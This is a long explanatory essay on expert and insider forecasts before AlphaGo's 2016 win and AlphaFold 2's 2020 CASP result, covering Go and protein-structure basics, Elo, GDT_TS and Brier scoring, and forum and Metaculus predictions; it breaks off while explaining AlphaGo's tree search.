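# Who was surprised by AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and what the missed forecasts show

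## What were the two milestones, and what does it mean to be surprised by one?

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are artificial intelligence systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In November 2020, the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction in which a score of about 90 counts as competitive with laboratory experiments.

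Both results are said to have come early. DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, an undated page on the company's website, places the win "a decade before experts thought possible". DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the announcement of the protein result, quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, as saying it came decades before many in the field would have predicted. Whether these claims hold up depends on what people had put on record beforehand and how much of the unpublished work they could see. An insider here is someone at the developing laboratory who had access to unpublished results. An outsider is anyone without that access, which includes most of the world's leading experts on Go programs or proteins.

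### Go, and how to measure strength at it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more territory at the end. White receives a few points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent a draw.

Go has simpler rules than chess, but the methods that won at chess failed at Go. A chess program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula (counting each side's remaining pieces gives a fairly good score) and works backwards to the best first move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997. Go has far more possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced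 AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves a turn over about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives fewer moves per turn and longer games, but the same totals.

Go was hard for computers both because of its size and because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. A stone placed early may decide a fight hundreds of moves later, and a player who is behind on territory often has a better strategic position that makes up for it. The best formulas that Gelly and colleagues knew of were about as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

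Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006, evaluates moves by playing games out, so it doesn't need the missing formula. The program keeps a tree of positions with a tally of visits and wins for each. It walks down the tree, preferring moves with a good record but giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves. It then adds the result to the tally of every position it passed through, stores one new position and starts again. The estimated value of a move is the number of wins divided by the number of tries. This estimate is useful because a position from which most careless continuations win is usually a good one.

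A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. To train one, programmers feed it examples with known answers, measure how far off its output is, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. Programmers do not write the rule that the network ends up applying, which made neural networks attractive for Go, because expert players cannot fully explain their own judgement. AlphaGo used neural networks inside a tree search to propose moves and judge positions.

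Amateur Go players start in the kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and then move up through the dan grades, from 1 to about 7. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free move that the weaker player takes at the start. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps, and a professional 2 dan is far stronger than an amateur 2 dan.

For finer comparisons researchers use the Elo rating, which came from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

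$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) give the standard example, in which a 200-point lead produces an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or 0.76. If the games are independent, the same player wins a best-of-five match about nine times in ten. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, one amateur dan corresponds to roughly 230 points, or a 79 percent chance of winning. (They print the formula with *e* in place of the usual 10, but only 10 gives 79 percent.) Ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared directly, which complicates comparisons between old computer programs and human professionals.

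### Proteins, and how to measure a prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can work out the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but a single structure may take years. According to DeepMind, by late 2020 they had deposited about 170,000 structures in the public archive, while about 180 million protein sequences were known.

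Predicting a protein's structure means computing the positions of the atoms in the folded protein from its sequence alone, a string of letters. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, trace the problem to a 1961 experiment in which Christian Anfinsen showed that, with some exceptions, the sequence encodes the shape. That gave good reason to think prediction was possible. There was also good reason to think it would be hard, since Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take some 10^300 shapes, too many for any computer to try one by one.

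Explaining how a protein folds is a different problem from predicting its final structure, though newspapers and many scientists call both "protein folding". It means working out which parts of the chain come together first and which intermediate shapes the chain passes through. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022) calls the loose usage a misnomer, since structure prediction aims at the end state and ignores the path. AlphaFold 2 addressed the end state, and *FoldPAthreader* (2024), which describes a method for predicting the path, treats AlphaFold 2 as something of a black box that leads from sequence to structure without showing how the protein gets there. A program can learn to predict final structures from many thousands of known examples, but experimental structures of the intermediates are lacking, as *Unavailability of experimental 3D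 structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2026) stresses in its title.

In the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi listed five problems that are all called protein folding, from predicting the shape of one compact section of a protein to finding the pathway by which a protein folds. He judged that AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the second problem, predicting the shape of a single ordinary chain given a list of related sequences. He wrote that solving the pathway might take 5, 10 or 100 years. Someone who predicted in 2015 that protein folding would remain unsolved for decades could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which problem they meant.

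CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. They release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to send in their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) describes the test as blind on both sides, because the predictors cannot see the answers and the independent assessors do not know whose models they are marking. A group therefore cannot tune its method to the answers or choose afterwards which proteins to report.

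The main score is GDT_TS. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts how many amino acids land close to their true positions, taking one carbon atom to stand for each. With P_d for the percentage that lands within d ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom),

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

The numbers are easier to picture with AlQuraishi's rough guide, which agrees well with the organisers' own rules of thumb.

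| GDT_TS | What the model looks like |
|---|---|
| 20 | No better than a random model |
| 50 | The chain takes broadly the right course, with much of it out of place |
| 70 | The overall fold is accurate, but many details are wrong |
| 90 | Nearly everything is in place, usually down to the side branches of the chain |

A perfect score of 100 is unrealistic because the experimental structures also contain errors. In their overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) put the practical ceiling before that round at around 90. AlphaFold 2 passed that level on many targets.

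Biologists outside the field more often use the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom and its true position. A lower RMSD is better. Because the distances are squared, one bad region can raise the RMSD sharply. If a model of a 100-amino-acid protein places 90 amino acids perfectly but the other 10, in a loose tail, are 20 ångströms out, it scores 90 on GDT_TS, but its RMSD is about 6 ångströms, which suggests a poor model. For models without such a stray part, the two measures agree, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues match a GDT_TS of 90 to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms.

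### Four things that go by the name of surprise

People who call AlphaGo or AlphaFold a surprise may mean that somebody got the date wrong. After the 2018 round of CASP, AlQuraishi wrote that the field would get the overall fold right in about four years, meaning a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 at the 2022 round. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. The phrase "a decade early" describes this kind of error, which is clear only if the predicted event is clearly defined. In the AlphaGo paper, "at least a decade away" refers to the first defeat of a professional without a handicap, which happened in October 2015 when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui. On DeepMind's website, the decade refers to the defeat of a world champion, which is harder.

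They may instead mean that somebody got the level wrong. Shortly before the 2020 results became public, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and guessed that its median score would be about 80. The announcement was imminent, so he wasn't wrong about the date, but his guess was still 12 points too low.

A forecast can be wrong about when a result will arrive or about how good performance will be at a given time, and the rate of progress converts one error into the other. If scores had been rising by two points a year, a 12-point error would equal six years of progress. If a new method has just raised the rate to ten points a year, the same error equals little more than one year. "Ten years early" can therefore mean that performance jumped by a huge amount, or only that the forecaster expected slow progress over that decade.

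In the third sense, a forecaster is surprised when an event they considered improbable happens. If they gave it a 10 percent chance, the forecast missed in a sense, but it was not necessarily a mistake. A player rated 200 Elo points below an opponent wins about one game in four, and one such win doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Checking whether someone's 10 percent forecasts are sound requires collecting many of them and seeing whether about one in ten comes true.

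A single outcome is still evidence, though weaker. If one forecaster gave an event a 60 percent chance and another gave it 10 percent, and the event happens, the result favours the first by six to one. Whether that is enough to trust the first forecaster more depends on how much one trusted each of them beforehand.

A forecast that gives only a date also leaves out how likely the expert thought an earlier arrival was. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. That implies a chance of about 7 percent in the first year and 13 percent over the first two. Arrival in the second year would be unusual, but it would do little to discredit the forecast. "At least a decade away" is a much stronger claim if taken literally, but few people who say such things attach a probability, so it is hard to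 know how wrong they were.

The fourth and by far the weakest kind of evidence is astonishment that people report afterwards. Ramakrishnan's remark, for example, concerns what many people "would have predicted", gives no names or dates, and comes from a press release in which DeepMind chose whom to quote. He may well have been right, but nobody can check the remark as it stands, and colleagues who had expected the result had less reason to comment.

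A forecast that someone states only after the event is better evidence than that, but weaker than a dated one. People tend to remember having expected what in fact happened, which makes the surprise look smaller, while the wish to honour an achievement can make it look larger. Neither bias affects a forecast written down in advance, and its wording can't change later. AlQuraishi is unusually careful on this point. He says he had also expected that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s, but adds that he never wrote this down. His account is plausible, but it should carry less weight than his published sentence about four years. That sentence also shows that a date doesn't help much if the forecast is vague about the level of performance it predicts. After the 2020 results, some people on Twitter quoted his old post as a correct prediction, and he had to insist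 that it was wrong.

### Scoring a probability

Where forecasters did give probabilities, the usual yardstick is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For N yes-or-no questions, with p_i the probability given to "yes" on question i, and o_i equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. A forecaster who gave 10 percent to something that then happened scores 0.81, and one who gave 30 percent scores 0.49. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors over every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles these figures and makes 2 the worst score. Some forecasting sites use that version, so two published scores can be compared only if they use the same scale.

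Because the error is squared, forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

The same formula shows why one bad score proves little. If a forecaster says 10 percent for ten events and one of them happens, the score is 0.01 for each of the nine that don't happen and 0.81 for the one that does. The average is 0.09, the best that any constant answer could achieve, but someone who saw only the 0.81 would think the forecaster was hopeless. Comparing averages over different sets of questions can also mislead, because some questions are harder than others. A fair comparison is between people who answered the same questions at about the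 same time.

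## What did people outside DeepMind expect of computer Go before 2016?

When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat on 27 January 2016, it wrote on Google's research blog that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. In March 2026, ten years after the Seoul match, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive repeated the figure in a slightly softer form, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that the win came a decade before "many experts" thought it possible. Neither text names an expert. The AlphaGo paper cites three sources for the claim, but they support it less well than one would expect.

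### Where the ten years came from

Silver and colleagues cite three sources for the claim that a win over a professional was at least a decade away: Jonathan Schaeffer's 2000 survey of game-playing programs, Martin Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go, and Alan Levinovitz's 2014 feature in *Wired*. A prediction in 2000 or 2002 that the win was at least ten years away would have been right, since the professional Fan Hui did not lose until October 2015. Both surveys also predate Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed Go programs after 2006.

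Pessimism made sense at the time. Schaeffer expected Go to "taunt AI researchers for many decades to come". Müller, an amateur 5 dan, had seen how weak the programs were. In 1998 he gave a leading program, Many Faces of Go, 29 free stones and still won, according to the list of matches on computer-go.info, a website run by Nick Wedd.

Both men were more hopeful when they returned to the subject in July 2014. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote that progress had slowed in the past few years but that researchers were optimistic. They predicted that programs would "eventually" play as well as the human grand masters, but gave no date.

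For *Wired*, Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone and helped to invent Monte Carlo tree search, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz wrote that even ten years might be too optimistic, so later versions of the forecast that say "at least" ten years are closer to his view than to Coulom's.

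Big Think's early summary of the feature also used the plural, writing that "experts" predicted at least ten more years. After the AlphaGo paper came out, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the ten-year forecast without naming any forecaster.

Coulom's opinion deserves weight because few people outside DeepMind knew more about computer Go, but it was one man's hedged guess. If he meant that a program had a 50 percent chance of winning within ten years, then, assuming the constant yearly chance worked out earlier, his guess implies a chance of about 13 percent of a win within two years, which is when AlphaGo won.

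People also cite a much longer forecast. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the *New York Times* quoted Piet Hut as saying it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, not an AI researcher. The reporter who interviewed him recalled the conversation almost twenty years later in an article carried by the Deccan Herald, and identified him correctly. Other writers dropped his name. The blog post *Notch one more for computers*, for example, reproduces a 2014 magazine passage that credits the forecast only to the newspaper's article.

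Hut had some reason for his view. That same month the professional Janice Kim gave HandTalk, one of the best programs of the day, a 25-stone head start and still won. But his remark shows only what an enthusiast thought nine years before the field's main breakthrough, so it isn't evidence of what specialists believed in 2015.

### How strong the programs were

Go programs improved in bursts. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first one to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987, though she warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered tournaments. From 1985 to 2000, a Taiwanese foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players at successively smaller handicaps. Programs won the 17-stone prize in 1991, the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes in 1995, and the 11-stone prize in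 1997. No program won the nine-stone prize or the 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about 1.3 million US dollars) offered for winning an even match.

Then progress stalled. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, reports that faster processors hardly helped from about 2000 to 2006 because the methods of the time could not make good use of the extra power. Monte Carlo tree search could use it, and programs soon became stronger. The table gives the smallest handicap with which a program beat a professional on the full board in each year, based on matches listed on computer-go.info.

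| Year | Fewest free stones | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | none | No full-board games against professionals listed |
| 2008 | 7 | Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba (4 dan) |
| 2009 | 6 | MoGo beat Li-Chen Chien (1 dan) |
| 2010 | 6 | Zen beat Ping-Chiang Chou (4 dan) |
| 2011 | 5 | Zen beat Kozo Hayashi (6 dan) |
| 2012 | 4 | Zen beat Masaki Takemiya (9 dan) |
| 2013 | 4 | Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida (9 dan) |
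| 2014 | 4 | Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda (9 dan) |
| 2015, in public | 4 | DolBaram beat Chikun Cho (9 dan) |

The opponents differ in strength, so the handicaps need converting to a common scale. Wedd treats a professional 1 dan as an amateur of 6⅓ dan, adds a third of a dan for each further professional grade, and counts a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½. On that scale, Aoba was a 7⅓ dan who lost after giving a handicap worth 6½ stones, which puts Crazy Stone at about 1 dan in December 2008. Takemiya's loss puts Zen at 5½ dan in March 2012.

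Zen's results against ordinary players on KGS, an internet Go server, tell much the same story. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post by an amateur 1 dan, lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. (*Computer Go*, a chronology of the field, dates the 5 dan rank to 2011.)

After 2012 the handicap stayed at four stones for three years. In 2015 two professionals gave three stones, Cho to Crazy Stone and Miori Shimosaka to Zen, and both professionals won. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, both times without a handicap. In November 2015, a month after AlphaGo's private match with Fan Hui, the professional Lian Xiao played a series against DolBaram, with the handicap changing by one stone after each game. DolBaram lost with four stones and with five, then won with six.

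Each row of the table is based on a single game, the best result of the year rather than a typical one. The hardware also varied widely. MoGo played one of its 2008 matches on an 800-node supercomputer, while some programs in 2014 ran on laptops. Still, only a large error in these figures could hide a program of professional strength.

There were signs by then that the plateau might end. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a neural network that had learned from professional games and chose its moves without looking ahead. It beat the older program GNU Go in 86 percent of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying that neural networks "look set to thrash" the best human players. The headline proved right, but the result alone was weak evidence for it. Silver and colleagues report that the same network won only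 12 percent of its games against Fuego, a program that used tree search.

Combining such networks with tree search worked better. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match, describes two cases that people making forecasts in 2014 had not seen. The best version of Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two researchers, reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan above the program's level a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks.

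### Drawing the line forward

Two outsiders extended the trend and got very different answers. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, calculated that programs would overtake the best humans in 2015, which Brundage counts as one year off. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That points to 2024, eight years too late.

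Any such forecast divides the number of dan still to gain by the number gained per year, and both were uncertain. On Wedd's scale, the best programs rose by about 4.7 dan between December 2008 and March 2012, or 1.4 a year, which left them 3½ dan below the top professionals. At that pace they would have closed the gap in the second half of 2014. The same calculation made in March 2015, after three years on a plateau, gives a rate of 0.75 dan a year and a date in late 2019. A forecast based on those three years alone would have given no date, because the programs made no progress on the scale in that time.

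The distance to the top was also hard to estimate. On the Elo scale in the AlphaGo paper, the best earlier programs stood somewhat below 2,200, and Brundage places Lee Sedol at around 3,500. At 230 points to a dan, the gap is about six dan rather than 3½, and closing it at 0.75 dan a year would have taken until about 2023. No outsider had those ratings before January 2016, but they show that someone who knew the data could still have forecast ten years. That forecast was more cautious than Bostrom's own figure of one dan a year, which would close either gap in well under a decade.

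Yamashita's forecast came close partly by luck. He extrapolated when computer Go was improving fastest, and Brundage accepts that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone the calculation in 2015, after progress had slowed. Brundage doubts that the date would have moved by ten years, and on most of these assumptions he is right.

The history of computer Go supports the long forecasts better than the slope of the line does. Progress had stalled once before, for most of a decade, until somebody found a new method. In early 2014 it had stalled again, and nobody could say when the next new method would arrive. Coulom and Bostrom published their forecasts before Clark and Storkey's network appeared that December.

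### People who expected it sooner

At the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling when a program would play Go better than any human. Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said within five years at most, or by 2020. That is the clearest forecast of a short timeline by an AI researcher.

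Brundage also relays an account from Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games. About a year before the AlphaGo announcement, Champandard attended a gathering of specialists who generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. This forecast was conditional and had no date. Its condition had already been met, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo.

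Both expectations were reported from memory. Brundage published them in March 2016, after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui had been announced, to argue that the result should have surprised people less. He adds that he and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic, but he does not quote the messages.

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, wrote that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee nine years later. But Hsu expected such a machine to use brute-force search like that used in chess, and thought Monte Carlo methods would play little part. AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

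A 2012 textbook on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a reward for success, is sometimes cited alongside these forecasts. According to the book, such methods could "hardly be employed well" in Go because it was so difficult to learn a value function, the formula for scoring positions that Go programs had always lacked. The book added that it would be very interesting to find methods that could learn an accurate value function and still evaluate it quickly. It thus identified the missing part about four years before AlphaGo supplied it, but did not predict that anyone would find it soon.

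### What the crowd thought in December 2015

Only one group of outsiders made a numerical forecast before the announcement. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Metaculus, 2015) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 22 December 2015. When it closed on 1 March 2016, 131 people had answered and the crowd forecast was 90 percent.

The forecast had started far lower. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post about forecasting sites, gives the probability as 30 percent before the news of the Fan Hui match and 90 percent after it. The forecast stayed below 100 percent partly because forecasters disagreed about whether that match was official enough to count. Another account gives the starting figure as about 20 percent.

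Metaculus's score for the crowd helps to choose between the two figures. It is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) over the life of the question, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer, so a constant 50 percent scores zero. The crowd scored −4.4. Five weeks at 30 percent followed by five at 90 percent would score about +3, while starting at 20 percent would give about −27. The true figure was therefore probably closer to 30 percent.

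AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in a private match in October, and Silver and colleagues had submitted their paper on 11 November, six weeks before the question opened. The 30 percent forecast was therefore much too low, though it was rather bold for people who could see only the public programs, which played professionals with four-stone handicaps.

The forecast also implied a wait much shorter than ten years. The question covered a single year. If the chance of a win is 30 percent every year, a win becomes more likely than not after about two years (0.7² = 0.49). At 20 percent a year, the chance is about even after three. Forecasters who gave even odds of a win within ten years would have answered about 7 percent. The comparison is limited because the question asked about any professional, not the world champion, and people who join a forecasting site to bet on technology are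 not a cross-section of experts.

### Was there a consensus?

Some researchers were surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI scientists the day after the announcement. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected AI to master Go in the next decade. They may have described their colleagues accurately, but they too spoke only after the event, and DeepMind had publicized the ten-year figure a day earlier. Conn also asked Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who called the advance impressive and significant but did not say when they had expected it.

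Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts on the future of computer Go, so nobody can say what share of them expected a ten-year wait. The leading Go programmer outside DeepMind held that view, with reservations, and it may have been the most common one. But the dates outsiders gave between 2011 and 2015 ranged from 2015 to about 2024, too wide a range to call a consensus.

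## What did DeepMind know about AlphaGo, and when?

DeepMind's work on Go began in 2014. Neural networks had recently become far better at recognising objects in photographs, and David Silver, Aja Huang and an intern, Chris Maddison, wanted to find out whether a network could look at a Go board in the same way and pick a good move without calculating ahead. This was a much narrower question than how to beat a champion. Silver, who led the project, gave this account in early 2020 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*David Silver*). He knew the outcome by then, but a paper and a forum post from the time support parts of his account.

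### A network that played without looking ahead

In December 2014, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues) described a 12-layer network trained on 27.4 million positions from games on KGS, with another 2 million held back for testing. The network took as input the stones on the board and some facts that follow directly from the rules, such as the number of empty points next to each group, and gave each of the board's 361 points a probability of being the expert's next move. Its first choice matched the expert's move in 55 percent of the test positions. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, tried the same test and scored 52 percent, give or take six percentage points. Earlier programs had scored 35 to 39 percent.

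A small three-layer network won 3 percent of its games against GNU Go, while the 12-layer network won 97 percent. The table gives the 12-layer network's results against several programs. A rollout is a quick game that a tree search plays to the end, so more rollouts mean a stronger opponent.

| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Games the network won |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | none | 97.2% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
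| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |

The network matched Pachi only at Pachi's lower setting, although the paper's abstract says that it matched a state-of-the-art search program. At the higher setting, which Silver and colleagues later listed at 2 dan on KGS, Pachi won nearly nine games in ten. The network's 11 percent win rate corresponds to a deficit of about 360 Elo points, or a dan and a half, so the network alone was around 1 kyu or 1 dan.

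Maddison and colleagues also reported that the network sometimes misjudged whether a large group of stones would live or die, which is the kind of question that tree search answers well. They had already tried combining the network with tree search. The network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, too slow to run at every step, so the search continued without waiting and used the network's output when it arrived. With 100,000 rollouts a move, the combination beat the network alone in 87 percent of games. The paper ends by predicting "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible", but gives no date.

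Very little of this was secret. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, had independently reached the same idea at Edinburgh, and their network achieved 44 percent accuracy. DeepMind's network was clearly better. It won between a third and just over half of its games against an old version of Fuego, depending on the thinking time, while the Edinburgh network had won 12 percent against the same version. But anyone who read both papers that winter had most of the scientific evidence DeepMind had published on the question, including evidence that search would help.

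### Silver's bet

Silver says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he found the strength of the network without search "profoundly surprising", so the developers were surprised too, but earlier than everyone else. The team had a bet on whether the network could beat a dan-level human without search. A dan player joined the team, played the network and lost. Silver says that from then on he felt that reaching world-champion level was "an inevitability", and he wanted DeepMind to be the one to do it. He discussed it with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and they added people to the project and made beating the best players its goal.

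The story is plausible, since the December results put the network at about the strength it needed to win such a game. But Silver doesn't say when the game took place or how strong the player was. Even taken at face value, "inevitable" doesn't specify a timeframe.

### Cambridge, February 2015

Charles Matthews, a British 3 dan who had taught Hassabis Go when Hassabis was a Cambridge undergraduate, heard him speak in Cambridge on 19 February 2015. In *Go and AI*, posted the next day on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Matthews (2015) wrote that Hassabis had announced that "go will be a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". DeepMind apparently had a machine that played at about Matthews's level, and it did not work by refining the methods that Go programmers had used before.

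This second-hand report is the best evidence of what the insiders expected, because somebody wrote it down a year before the Seoul match and another member quoted the sentence within the hour. When readers argued over "solved", Matthews replied that the wording was his own and that he was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue reached at chess. He added that the only clear prediction was of dramatic progress. If Hassabis did mean Deep Blue's level, the forecast was right to the year.

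It was also bolder than it looks now. A 3 dan machine was weaker than the best public programs, since Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS years before. On the scale used earlier for handicap games, a top professional is about 9 amateur dan, so the machine still had about six dan to gain. To do that by the end of 2016, it had to improve by more than three dan a year, when public programs had averaged between 0.75 and 1.4. But when Hassabis spoke, he had a new method that was improving quickly, and he controlled how many people and computers DeepMind would put into it.

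### How the forum answered

Most of those who replied did not believe it. One member offered to bet "a few grand" against the prediction. Another asked why, if Go was to be solved by 2016, chess would not be solved tomorrow. A third distinguished several meanings of "solved" and thought a single provably correct solution might take about 400 years with the techniques of the day. They were right about the strict meaning, but Hassabis almost certainly wasn't using the word that way. The third writer also made a forecast about playing strength, saying he would be more than surprised if a program were stronger than the strongest human in 2016. The result of the Seoul match contradicted that forecast.

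A 4 dan player from Cambridge posted a link to the December paper less than an hour after Matthews wrote. The man who wanted to bet read it and objected that predicting 55 percent of expert moves means little unless you know what the network plays the other 45 percent of the time. He said a program that misjudges the status of groups "plays shape and doesn't read". He also objected that the network matched the search programs only when they ran at reduced strength. He thought the work might be a significant breakthrough, but "probably not by 2016".

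Both complaints were sound, and the results against Pachi support the second. (He had also accused the paper of claiming 6 dan strength, but another member pointed out that it claimed only to predict moves as accurately as a 6 dan player.) His mistake was to treat a first result as a guide to how far the method could go. The same paper showed that bigger networks played far better and that adding search helped a lot. Its network also did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, which usually means that a larger network could do better.

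Somebody else on the forum more or less described AlphaGo. He suggested letting the tree search take its candidate moves from the network. He said some people thought this could produce a program of professional strength, and called that "a bit of a leap of faith". The next day, on the second page of *Go and AI*, another member estimated that the expert's move would be among the network's top ten 99.75 percent of the time. That estimate treated each guess as independent of the others, and the figure measured in the paper was 94 percent.

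People who knew how slowly programs had been improving were reasonable to start from disbelief. But perhaps they gave too little weight to the fact that the claim came from Hassabis, who could see results that they could not and had named a year close enough to embarrass him if he was wrong. On 27 January 2016, the member who had posted the link returned to the thread, wrote "They deliver", and asked whether it was time for the would-be bettor to pay up.

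### How AlphaGo worked

By the autumn of 2015 the team had turned the bare network into a complete program. Silver and colleagues built it in four steps.

They began with a network much like the one from 2014. They called it a policy network because it gives a probability for each possible move. They trained it on about 28 million positions from human games and held back another million for testing. It predicted expert moves with 57 percent accuracy. They also trained a much cruder predictor for rollouts, which was right only 24 percent of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

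Next they made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked against only one opponent. With *p*(*a*|*s*) for the probability of move *a* in position *s*, ρ for the network's weights, and *z* equal to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each move of each game changed the weights by

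$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

Training made every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. A single game is a poor guide to which moves were good, but averaging over 1.28 million games removes much of the luck. The training took one day on 50 graphics processors. The new network beat the one it had started from in more than 80 percent of games. Without any search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, the setting at which the 2014 network had won 11 percent. That gain of about 660 Elo points answers the complaint about weakened opponents.

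The third step was to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, and this supplied the missing formula for judging positions. When the team trained one on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. So the team generated more than 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it used a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

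Finally they put both networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

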